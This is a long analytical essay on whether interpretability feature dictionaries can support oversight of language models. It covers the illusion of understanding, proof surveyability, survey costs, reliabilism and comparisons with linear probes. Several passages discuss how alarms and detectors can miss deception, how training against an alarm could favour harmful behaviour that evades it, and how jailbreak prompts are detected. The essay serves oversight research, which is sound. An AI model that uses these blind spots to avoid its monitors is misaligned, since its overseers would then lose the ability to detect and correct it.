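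Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, are more hopeful. They criticise much research on explaining AI for using a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which applies separate tools to separate questions and never shows how a system works as a whole. They recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by identifying its working parts, locating them and testing how they interact.

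One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, and pointing out that the label influenced the result wouldn't explain it. But researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded to both an object and its written name, and anyone who knew this could predict the mistake.

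The main case that Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied is a group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The group spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers made pictures of what each neuron responded to most, sorted the neurons into families and traced the connections between them. They found that detectors of simple stripes feed into detectors of rough lines, which feed into detectors of lines and early curves, and these combine into detectors of full curves. They used artificial images with different colours and fillings to rule out the possibility that the neurons recognised a few particular curved objects.

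One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation, and found that it responded very similarly to the original on the same images. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. It tests an explanation of how the parts fit together better than steering does, because a mistake about that would have shown up in the new network's responses.

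The result shows that at least part of a neural network can meet Humphreys's standard. But detecting curves is a well-defined task in the first layers of a vision model, and the result concerns neurons, not features from a dictionary. An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't show how to write weights that would answer similar questions about other cities.

Kästner and Crook reply to several worries of this kind. One is that large models have too many parameters. They answer that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. In InceptionV1, for example, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles. Another worry is that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network does, but Kästner and Crook point out that scientists often invent new ones. A third is that networks can't be divided into parts with separate functions.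 They answer that this is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts will show how far networks can be divided. This is fair, but it means their optimism about language models is a hypothesis, which success with curves supports only to the extent that language models are organised in a similar way.

Grindrod raises a different doubt, about whether features are the parts that make up meanings. On the view he examines, a model represents "king" by combining features such as masculine, royal and leader. The strongest argument for this view seems to be that an autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding up features, so the features must be the parts.

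He answers with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns will be identical, and she can recombine them to rebuild different words. The columns are parts of the printed sheets but not of the words' meanings. Similarly, a feature can be useful for rebuilding activations without being part of what they mean.

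Grindrod finds further reason for doubt in the features themselves. When Bricken and colleagues' small model processed the word "growing" in the third sentence of Melville's *Moby-Dick*, four features were noticeably active. One was for forms of "grow", another for the ending "-ing", and the other two for first-person words and verbs to do with the body. Grindrod chose this case because it was unusually clean, yet the first feature captures nearly all of the word's meaning without analysing it into anything simpler. Randomly chosen features from a Gemma dictionary were also very specific, such as one for roofs and another for video compression standards.

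He concludes that features fit better with holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on its relations to many others. Features, like words, would then belong to a network of similarities instead of forming a more basic level beneath it. His holism is about meaning, so the model's calculations could still have separable parts. The curve detectors, for example, could be modular even if word meanings are holistic. But if he is right, a dictionary that lists features separately leaves out relations that help determine what each one means. Readers would need to know a feature's neighbours as well as its label, as they did with the five coffee features in layer 18.

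### More than a feeling

A reader who sees features labelled "Texas" and "capital" next to the answer "Austin" will probably feel that she understands it. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, warns against relying on this feeling. He considers understanding an ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, which people show by controlling something, anticipating what it will do or explaining it. The sense of understanding is separate from this ability. It helps people decide when to stop looking for more information, but it can be wrong.

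He draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues in which people rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how various devices work. The participants then explained the devices in detail, answered questions that experts considered central, and read a short expert explanation. After each step they rated their original understanding again. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were surprised at how little they had known. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories.

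Keil suggests several causes, two of which seem especially relevant to labels. People who know what a part is for may feel they also understand how it works. Someone who learns that brakes slow a car, for example, may think she understands brake lines and brake pads. A label such as "errors in code" likewise gives a feature's topic but not how the model detects errors or what it does about them. People also mistake what they can see for what they know. A reader with a screen full of labelled features can find an explanation for almost any answer after seeing it, which is much easier than predicting the answer.

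These experiments tested ordinary people on familiar devices. Ylikoski extends the idea to scientists as a hypothesis, but admits that he found little direct research on it. His reasons are plausible. Scientists have the same kind of minds as everyone else, and on questions nobody has answered yet, they have no expert's answer to compare with their own. Researchers who study language models have no such answer either. When Lindsey and colleagues counted a quarter of their prompts as successes, they relied partly on their own sense of insight, although they backed up their main examples with experiments.

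Two of the sources of illusion he lists are easy to recognise here: mistaking description for explanation, and circular reasoning. A list of the 300 features that were active during an answer may be accurate without showing which of them affected the answer. And if researchers label a feature "deception" because it is active when the model deceives people, they add very little by saying that the model deceived someone because that feature was active. The explanation becomes informative only when they show what activated the feature and what changes when they suppress it.

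A subtler mistake is to confuse understanding a tool with understanding what it is used to study. Ylikoski points out that learning a difficult theory is a real achievement, which makes it easy to think that one now understands the phenomenon as well. Similarly, a researcher who has spent months with a feature dictionary may know its features well, but only successful predictions and interventions would show that she also understands the model.

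He recommends making explanations more explicit, for instance by stating exactly what they are meant to explain. The question "Why did the model say Austin?" is vague. The Texas features help explain why it said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not why it said "Austin" rather than "Houston", which is also in Texas. Explaining that requires the feature for capitals. He also suggests writing an explanation out as a deductive argument, which exposes hidden assumptions but not vague filler words, and a label can easily be such a word.

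Researchers could adapt Keil's method to test whether people who read feature labels understand the model or only feel that they do. The readers would study the features behind a set of answers and rate their own understanding. They would then predict, before anyone ran the model, how its answers would change if the prompt changed or if someone raised or lowered a feature. They would also propose a change that would produce a given new answer.

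One comparison group should see only the prompts and answers, because general knowledge is enough to guess that replacing Dallas with Oakland will turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". Another should get plausible but wrong labels, taken from other features. If this group felt as confident as the readers with the correct labels and predicted as well, the labels would have added only confidence. The most informative questions are those where common sense gives the wrong answer, such as what the tennis feature does at a coefficient of 1. Readers should also state how sure they are of each prediction. If their sense of understanding is reliable, about nine in ten of the predictions they are 90% sure of will be correct.

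## Can millions of labelled features be surveyed?

An experiment like this would cover a few hundred features at most, but the largest dictionaries have millions. To rely on a whole dictionary, overseers would need some way to check all its parts and see how they fit together. Philosophers argued about a similar problem in the late 1970s, after mathematicians published a proof that nobody could check by hand.

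### Checking a proof and grasping it

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) explains that the proof starts by assuming that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list, but that no arrangement on the list can occur in a smallest five-colour map, so no such map exists. According to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026), the list had 1,834 arrangements, and a computer program checked each one.

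In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable. He said the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Confidence in the result depended partly on evidence that computers work properly, and he concluded that the proof had brought experiments into mathematics.

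Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, it produces a proof in the ordinary sense even if no mathematician can follow it, just as a good mathematician's proof is still a proof when a weaker mathematician gets lost. Beisbart notes that, on this view, Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements, using the computer. Mathematicians were divided too. Appel recalled that at one early talk the people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while the people under 40 could not believe a proof that needed 700 pages of hand calculation.

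Some of the disagreement came from the word "survey", which, Secco and Pereira point out, Tymoczko sometimes used to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying every step. Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, distinguished local from global surveyability. As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if people can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp that the steps suffice to prove the theorem. A proof can be locally surveyable without being globally surveyable. Even Tymoczko admitted that a complete printout of the computer's work would be of little use to mathematicians.

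A local survey of a feature dictionary would check every label against its feature. A global survey would show how the features together produce the model's behaviour. The comparison with proofs is imperfect because a list of labels, unlike the steps of a proof, doesn't lead to a stated conclusion. Someone has to supply one, such as "this model will never help anyone make a weapon", before it makes sense to ask whether the features are enough to establish it.

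### How long a survey would take

At one minute per label, reading all 34 million labels in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 567,000 hours, or 283 working years of 2,000 hours each. One person could read 4.8 million of them in a 40-year career. The job is smaller if readers can skip dead features, since Gao and colleagues put the number of live ones at only 12 million. Those would take 100 working years, so a staff of 100 could read them all in a year.

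In a minute, a person can read a label and glance at a few examples, but can't check whether the label is right. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 200 passages. Doing this by hand for 12 million features, at ten seconds a passage, would take about 3,300 working years. A government or a very large company could hire enough people, but they would have covered only one layer of one model, and would have to start again when the model's developer trained a new dictionary for its next model.

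These figures are for features taken one at a time. An overseer also has reason to worry about combinations, since features for "chemical synthesis" and "hiding one's purpose" may each be harmless alone but not together. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ for 34 million features. At a minute per pair, checking them all would take 4.8 billion working years, or about seven months if all eight billion people on Earth worked on it full time. Triples would take the same people nearly seven million years.

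Most of those pairs probably never occur together, but reviewing only the features active on a particular text could still take months. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, so a typical text of 1,000 tokens produces fewer than 300,000 feature activations at one layer. A person can read such a text in about five minutes, but reading labels for 300,000 activations at a minute each would take two and a half working years. Many activations are repeats. If each feature were active on ten tokens, there would be 30,000 different labels, which would take about three months to read. With 300 active features, each token also has 44,850 pairs, or about 45 million across the text, and going through them would take longer than reading every label in the dictionary.

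| Survey | Number of items | Working years | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features in one 1,000-token text, at one layer | 300,000 | 2.5 | One person, for very few texts |
| Labels of all live features | 12 million | 100 | A large staff |
| Labels of all features | 34 million | 283 | A large staff |
| Pairs active together in that one text | 45 million | 374 | A large staff, for very few texts |
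| Live features, each tested on 200 passages | 2.4 billion passages | 3,300 | A government or very large company |
| All pairs of features | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 billion | Nobody, in practice |
| All triples of features | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Nobody |

*Except for the passages, which take ten seconds each, the times assume one minute per item. The two rows for a single text assume 300 active features on every token, although the published average is lower.*

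A local survey is therefore essentially impossible for one person but only practically difficult for a large organisation. A global survey that inspected combinations of features would be impossible for any group of humans. This agrees with Søgaard's view that size alone can make a model opaque, as long as nobody finds a shorter way to survey the features.

### Grouping features into families

Sorting features into families and reading only the families' names would shorten a survey. Templeton and colleagues found that features whose directions are close together tend to have related meanings. The nearest neighbours of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for instance, include features for particular places in San Francisco. The researchers also say that exploring millions of features is an important open problem that they do not solve.

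Grouping features into families would save a lot of time. If every family had 1,000 members, one person could read all 34,000 family names in about 14 weeks, but considering every pair of families would still take 4,800 working years. With 34,000 features in each family, one person could read the 1,000 names in 17 hours, and a team of five could consider every pair within a year. But a name that covers 34,000 features would have to be as broad as "places" or "programming", and a reader would learn very little from it.

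*Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds a "mesoscopic" kind of surveyability between the local and the global, in which a person grasps elementary steps as a group. Appel and Haken also relied on grouping. There are infinitely many possible maps, but they had to consider only 1,834 arrangements because they had *proved* that any smallest map needing five colours must contain one of them.

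Researchers have no such proof for families of features. Having similar directions is evidence that two features have similar meanings, but it does not guarantee that they do the same thing in the model. Someone who has examined ten members of a family of 1,000 therefore can't infer how the other 990 behave. An overseer would want to find the exceptions. A feature for deceiving customers, for example, could belong to a family called "retail", and someone who read only the family names would miss it.

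Families based on what features do would be more useful. If researchers could show that every member of a family affects the model's output in the same way, they could treat the family as a single part, just as the programmer who understands a half-adder can treat it as a single step. Similar labels would only suggest where to start, and researchers would have to test each family by experiment.

### Dividing the work

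A staff of 283 people could read all the labels in a year, but each would read only a small part. Mathematicians have accepted at least one result on this basis, the theorem that classifies all finite simple groups, though nobody has read its whole proof. These groups are the building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that the proof runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages and that over 100 mathematicians contributed to it.

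Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the mathematicians know the proof between them. Each contributor understood her own part and could have taught it to others, and a few people at the centre knew how the parts fitted together. The proof also contains many small errors, which mathematicians tolerate because they expect that the community of experts, rather than any one reader, could fix them with known techniques.

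The history is also a warning, because the proof was declared complete while it still had a serious gap. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, made the announcement in the early 1980s, and two mathematicians filled the gap only in 2004, with a monograph of about 1,000 pages. When a colleague asked John Thompson, a leading contributor, whether he would ever find a group that the classification had missed if that were his only way into heaven, he reportedly said "Absolutely not" and "No chance."

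Mathematicians reassure themselves that somebody would have noticed a group missing from the classification of finite simple groups by now, because so many people have approached the subject from so many directions. Readers of a feature dictionary couldn't say this if each label were read once, for a minute, by one person. They would also lack a plan like Gorenstein's, which divided the proof into 16 stages and so gave contributors an idea of what their results were for. Someone who reads 120,000 labels in a year learns what that many features respond to, according to their labels. If she and her colleagues pooled what they learned, the organisation would have a complete local survey. But no one would have the connecting knowledge that a global survey requires, because nobody's job was to find out how the features interact.

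People who divide work also have to trust one another. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a widely accepted view that science depends on trust between people who can answer for what they do. A scientist who can't check a colleague's results has to trust that the colleague didn't fake them, and can hold her responsible if she did. Scientists may also use instruments they don't understand, if somebody else understands them and takes responsibility for them. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI systems break this arrangement. Even their developers don't fully understand how they work, so scientists who rely on them have nobody to trust.

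Each member of a reading staff could take responsibility for her own reading, but a language model wrote the labels she reads. Koskinen is particularly concerned about labelling choices that involve values. If the model labels a feature "persuasion" where a person might have written "manipulation", that choice, which no person made, could determine whether an overseer ever looks at the feature.

Koskinen's standard may be too strict, since researchers who test a labelling model can answer for its error rate even if they can't explain how it works. Durán and Formanek defend simulations on similar grounds, and Koskinen replies that they don't distinguish trust from reliance. The distinction matters most to an overseer when a decision depends on one label. Even if she knows that 5% of labels are wrong, she can't tell from that whether this is one of them, and if the label looks odd, no author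 can explain it.

### Searching the labels

Overseers could search the feature labels for words such as "deceive" or "bioweapon" without reading most of the dictionary. A search takes seconds and can lead them straight to relevant features, which they can then test. Templeton and colleagues report features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and dangerous weapons, among other safety concerns.

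A search finds only what somebody thought to look for, and often misses some of that. One feature in the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries responds to errors in code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on an attempt to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of errors, so someone who searched for "errors in code" and found this feature might mistake it for the model's whole representation of bugs.

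It is also hard to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose that a dictionary of 34 million features has 340 that concern deception, and that a search finds 250 of them. It misses the other 90 because their labels use phrases such as "flattering a client" or "cover story". An overseer could look for them by reading 10,000 labels at random, which would take about a month, but the chance that her sample would include even one of the 90 is less than 3%.

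A reader who surveys every feature may come across one for a kind of behaviour that nobody had imagined, and recognise it as dangerous. No improvement in searching can quite match this. Searching by meaning instead of by exact words would find a feature labelled "cover story", but only if somebody had thought to look for deception.

### AI agents as readers

AI agents could read every label without getting tired, and they could look for anything suspicious instead of a fixed list of words. If reading a label cost as little as Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing one, reading all 34 million would cost about $6,800, but examining every pair of features would cost about $116 billion. Agents would therefore still need a way to choose which pairs to examine.

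Computers have searched similar numbers of cases before. *Computer proofs*, an archived forum discussion, describes how the mathematician Lam used a collection of small programs to rule out a projective plane of order 10, a kind of finite geometry. The search covered 100 trillion cases, about a sixth of the number of pairs in the dictionary. Lam had hoped to find such a plane, because anybody could then have checked it easily. Since the programs found none, mathematicians had to trust the whole search. Lam was fairly confident in it because the programs had checked their own consistency and the result agreed with mathematicians' expectations.

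Overseers would face the same asymmetry if AI agents read the labels for them. If an agent reports that feature 20,417,033 seems to be active when the model flatters people into bad decisions, a person can test this in an afternoon. But if the agent reports that it read all 34 million labels and found nothing dangerous, she can't confirm this without repeating the survey. She could plant 100 labels she knows are dangerous and count how many the agent finds. If it finds 95, she has some idea of how often it misses dangers like the planted ones, but not of how often it misses dangers she couldn't imagine.

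The displacement argument applies to an agent that reads the labels as much as to the model that wrote them. Teller argued that mathematicians had surveyed the proof of the four-colour theorem by means of a computer, and one could likewise say that the overseer has surveyed the dictionary by means of the agent. But Teller's argument assumed that the computer used the same methods of proof as people do. Appel and Haken's program followed rules that people could read, and Appel pointed out that a doubtful reader could write her own program and run the same check. An agent that judges whether a label sounds dangerous doesn't follow any rule that a person could write down. A second agent might give the same verdict, but possibly because it has the same blind spots.

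### Why machine-checked proofs are different

Mathematicians now routinely accept proofs that nobody has surveyed, so it may seem unfair to require that someone survey a dictionary of features. They can accept such proofs because computers can check them. One example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Wilson Quarterly's *Monster Math* cites the mathematician Ian Stewart's estimate that just reading the proof would take about 30 years. According to Science, twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a formal language, and a computer verified every step. Mathematicians have done the same for the four-colour theorem.

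A program called a proof checker makes this possible. It contains a small core that applies the permitted rules of logic and rejects any step that breaks one. The core is short enough for people to read and test. They don't have to trust the proof's author, even if it is an opaque AI system, because the core would reject a false step. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that the four-colour proof needed more use of the computer, not less. He wanted a single run of one program, together with a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes.

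The check doesn't make the proof globally surveyable. A mathematician may know that every step is valid without understanding why the theorem is true. People also still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lipton asks in *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), "Who proves that the specification is correct?" For many theorems this isn't a serious worry, because the statement is short and many people can read it.

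A simple program can check a dictionary's arithmetic, because the encoder and decoder are short formulas. It can confirm, for example, that a feature's activity on a given text is 3.2, or that the reconstruction differs from the original activation by a certain amount. It can't check the labels this way, because no rule of logic derives a label such as "errors in code" from a feature's weights.

Researchers could make some labels exact, for example by replacing "days of the week" with the claim that the feature's activity is above 1 on seven particular words and zero on all others. A program could test this on every word the model knows, but a feature's activity also depends on the preceding text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion texts of two tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 100,000. Testing every text soon becomes impossible, so researchers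 would need a proof that covers all texts. For a label such as "deception", they would also need an exact definition of deception, and a long definition would be as easy to get wrong as the label.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) connects explanations of a model with formal proofs about it, such as a proof that the model gives the right answer on at least 90% of all possible inputs. The method measures how well people understand a model by how short such a proof can be while still guaranteeing high accuracy.

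"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies tiny networks, built like language models but with one layer, that output the largest number in a short list. If the list has four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. But the proof is very long, because its length is measured by the computation needed to check it.

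A person who knows how the model works can replace 16.8 million runs with about two thousand checks. These networks have an attention head that attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Simplifying a little, the person checks that the head attends more to the larger number in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. A further argument then shows that the model must answer correctly on every list where that difference in attention is large enough.

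Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and tried them on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. When two proofs relied on different explanations, the one with the explanation more faithful to the model tended to guarantee higher accuracy. An explanation that merely sounded right would not have led to a valid proof with a useful guarantee.

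This is the closest thing to a global survey of a network, because the proof shows that the parts are sufficient for a stated conclusion. The proof doesn't use labels, so it would be just as short and valid if someone replaced every label with a random number. Whether features pass this test therefore doesn't depend on how good their labels are.

The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that their explanations left small errors with no apparent pattern, and that these errors add up. For example, the understood part of a model might give the right answer a lead of 20 points over its nearest rival, while 25 leftover parts each shift that lead by 1 point up or down. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total shift of about 5 points, and the model gets the answer wrong about once in 100,000 inputs.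 But someone who knows only the size of each shift can't rule out that all 25 lower the lead at once, which would turn it into a deficit of 5. She therefore can't prove that the model's answer is right, even though it almost always is.

Working out what the leftover parts do on each input would recover the guarantee, but it would also make the proof long again, because a short proof has to rely on a pattern and the leftover parts are what remains after people have described the patterns they know.

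For a language model, the leftover part is much larger than in this example. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained at a single layer. A proof that used those features would have to allow for the worst effects the unexplained part could have, including those on every later layer.

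## Does oversight need a survey, or only a reliable detector?

Nobody can inspect every combination of a language model's features, or yet prove that the model will never help anyone make a weapon. An overseer might not need to do either if she had a reliable detector. She could monitor a single feature, such as the one for biological weapons, and investigate whenever it became active. People similarly trust smoke detectors without listing everything in the building that might burn. But she would need evidence that the detector goes off when it should.

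### Trust without inspection

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism to explain how such evidence can justify belief in a result. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On their account, someone who believes a claim because a simulation supports it is justified if the simulation is reliable, even if she can't see inside it. Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes one good cup, the next will probably be good too, which isn't true of a bad machine that made a good cup by luck.

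Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement for scientists, who have to give reasons for trusting the procedure they used to check a simulation. Those reasons can depend on further procedures. For example, a simulation of how cities become segregated shouldn't be trusted if the program that generates its starting positions doesn't make them random. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of procedures ends.

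Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends the view to machine learning and contrasts it with transparency, which justifies belief in an output by showing how the algorithm produced it. Researchers built feature dictionaries in pursuit of transparency, but an overseer who uses one feature as an alarm has switched to the other kind of justification. She could identify the feature by a number instead of a label, provided it was active at the right times.

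Durán thinks an algorithm needs more than accuracy to be reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time, and they announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán considers the network unreliable because it used only facial traits, such as the distance between the eyes, and had no connection to any scientific understanding of crime. A deception detector could likewise do well in tests by responding to something that happened to accompany deception in the test examples.

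### Four grounds for relying on a feature

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, and they consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out its intended calculation. This is easy for a feature, because the encoder is a short formula that anyone can recompute. Validation compares the results with the world. An overseer would run the model on texts that people have already classified and count how often the feature misses a dangerous text or activates on a harmless one. This works well for a biological weapons detector, because people can tell by reading whether a text is about such weapons. It works less well for a deception detector, because someone has to establish independently what the model was doing.

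Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people affected was 5 to 10% larger in the population model. The agreement on timing gave researchers a reason to believe the predicted timing. An overseer could similarly train several dictionaries, with different sizes and training rules, and check whether their alarms go off on the same texts. Agreement would show that the alarm did not depend on one particular training run. It would be weaker evidence about misses, since all the dictionaries could share a gap, such as one caused by absorption.

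A detector's track record takes time to build, and developers who train a new model also have to train a new dictionary, so the record covers the method rather than the feature now in use. Durán and Formanek warn that a technique with a history of success in one field can introduce errors in another. The record also shows false alarms but not misses, because staff investigate the conversations that trigger the alarm and nobody investigates the ones that didn't trigger it. A year without incidents may mean that the model did nothing dangerous, or that the alarm missed something dangerous.

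That leaves expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek call a rather weak source by itself because experts' judgements can be idiosyncratic. They give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Data on AI systems escaping human control are scarcer still, but experts on this question have much less to base their judgements on. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a behavioural test, it is hard to tell whether its training taught it to behave well or just to pass such tests. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

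### Rare harms and hidden ones

Even a very accurate alarm will mostly be wrong about something rare. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of those that the alarm catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that set it off by mistake. The probability that a conversation is harmful, given that the alarm went off, is

s p / (s p + f (1 − p)).

If one conversation in a million is harmful, and a detector flags 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones, about one alarm in a thousand will be correct. Ten million conversations would contain about ten harmful ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms. An organisation could cope with that by having people, or a slower and more careful program, check every alarm.

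Misses are the harder problem because estimating their rate requires known cases of the harm. If an overseer has ten cases and the alarm catches them all, she can rule out only miss rates above about 26%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the alarm would have to catch all of about 300 cases. People can write examples of some harms themselves, but nobody has 300 genuine cases of a language model secretly working against its developers, and staged cases may look different inside the model. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the harm, since autoencoders missed almost all the rare features in the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues.

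Paul Humphreys raised a related objection to reliabilism in 2020, arguing that reliability depends on how bad a process's errors are as well as how many it makes. If a program that identifies suspects from photographs is nearly always right but wrongly places one innocent person at the scene of a crime, that error may be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Humphreys calls these "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

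Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real challenge. He replies by separating accidents from systematic errors. If someone reruns the algorithm under similar conditions and the error doesn't recur, she may treat it as bad luck and keep trusting the algorithm. If it does recur, she should look for the evidence of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For instance, a face-recognition program tested on bare faces may be reliable for those but not for people in surgical masks. In another of his cases, a program wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

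Allowing for bad luck hardly helps with a feature, because its activity on a given text is the result of a fixed calculation. An alarm that misses a text once will normally miss it every time. The advice to state the conditions under which the alarm is reliable is better, but people often learn which condition matters from a failure. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight. Engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed was too large a number for the space the program had set aside for it. An overseer takes the same kind of risk by moving an alarm from web pages to long tasks that a model carries out alone.

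Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but object, among other things, that Durán and Formanek treat reliability as a property of the computer system, when beliefs result from the system and its user together. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the program's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt studied a robot that helps emergency services map radiation. Its map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this might take a clear map to mean that the room is safe. An overseer could similarly take an inactive feature to mean that nothing is wrong.

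They also argue that Durán and Formanek don't say how often a process has to be right to count as reliable, and that this threshold should rise with the stakes. A person who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may know enough to skip Friday's queue if a late deposit would cost her a small fine, but not if it would be a disaster. By this standard, an alarm for biological weapons needs much more evidence than an alarm for spam, and that evidence is harder to get.

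Most users can't gather this evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, its important design choices and the problems that developers expect. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, because someone has to know enough about the system to guess how it might fail.

A smoke detector also has the advantage that smoke doesn't adapt to it. Schmidt and Blatt cite the objection that the usual sources of reliability are weak against deliberate attacks, which call for continuing tests of a different kind. A similar problem could arise without an attacker. If developers penalised a model during training whenever the alarm went off, training would favour both harmless behaviour and harmful behaviour that didn't activate the feature.

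### Features against simple probes

Features also have a competitor. A *linear probe* is a simple detector that researchers train on the model's activations, using examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It computes a score

s = w · x + b

from the activation x, using a list of weights w and a constant b. The alarm goes off if the score is above a threshold.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder scores features in the same way, but its weights are trained to rebuild activations, whereas a probe's are trained to separate labelled examples. Every feature is therefore a probe that researchers could have trained, so it shouldn't beat the best probe on the training examples. It might still do better on new kinds of text if the probe picked up accidental patterns in its examples and the feature corresponds to a real concept.

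Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this hope in 2025 on Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors to recognize prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful. Some prompts in the data contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding passage. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 others from different collections, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training.

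Linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single feature separated even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes were significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent.

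The dictionary did help in another way, by showing that the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. A detector could have scored well by detecting brackets, much as the network for criminal faces scored well without any concept of crime. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before comparing the methods, and doing so may have helped the linear probes too. They think they could probably have found the problem without a dictionary, given more time.

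One task might be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It compared two hypothetical practitioners, who each pick the method that does best on validation examples and then apply it to a test set. The first chooses among five ordinary methods, and the second can also choose detectors built from features. With plenty of data, the second practitioner chose features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score was slightly lower than the first's.

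Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured features. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. Features brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty. They also tested eight tasks in which the new texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example in language. Features often did worse than an ordinary probe on these tasks.

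One of those eight tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Using only the feature that a language model rated most relevant slightly improved the results on the new texts. But on a task about politicians, the detector needed all eight features. The labels therefore weren't a reliable guide to which features to keep.

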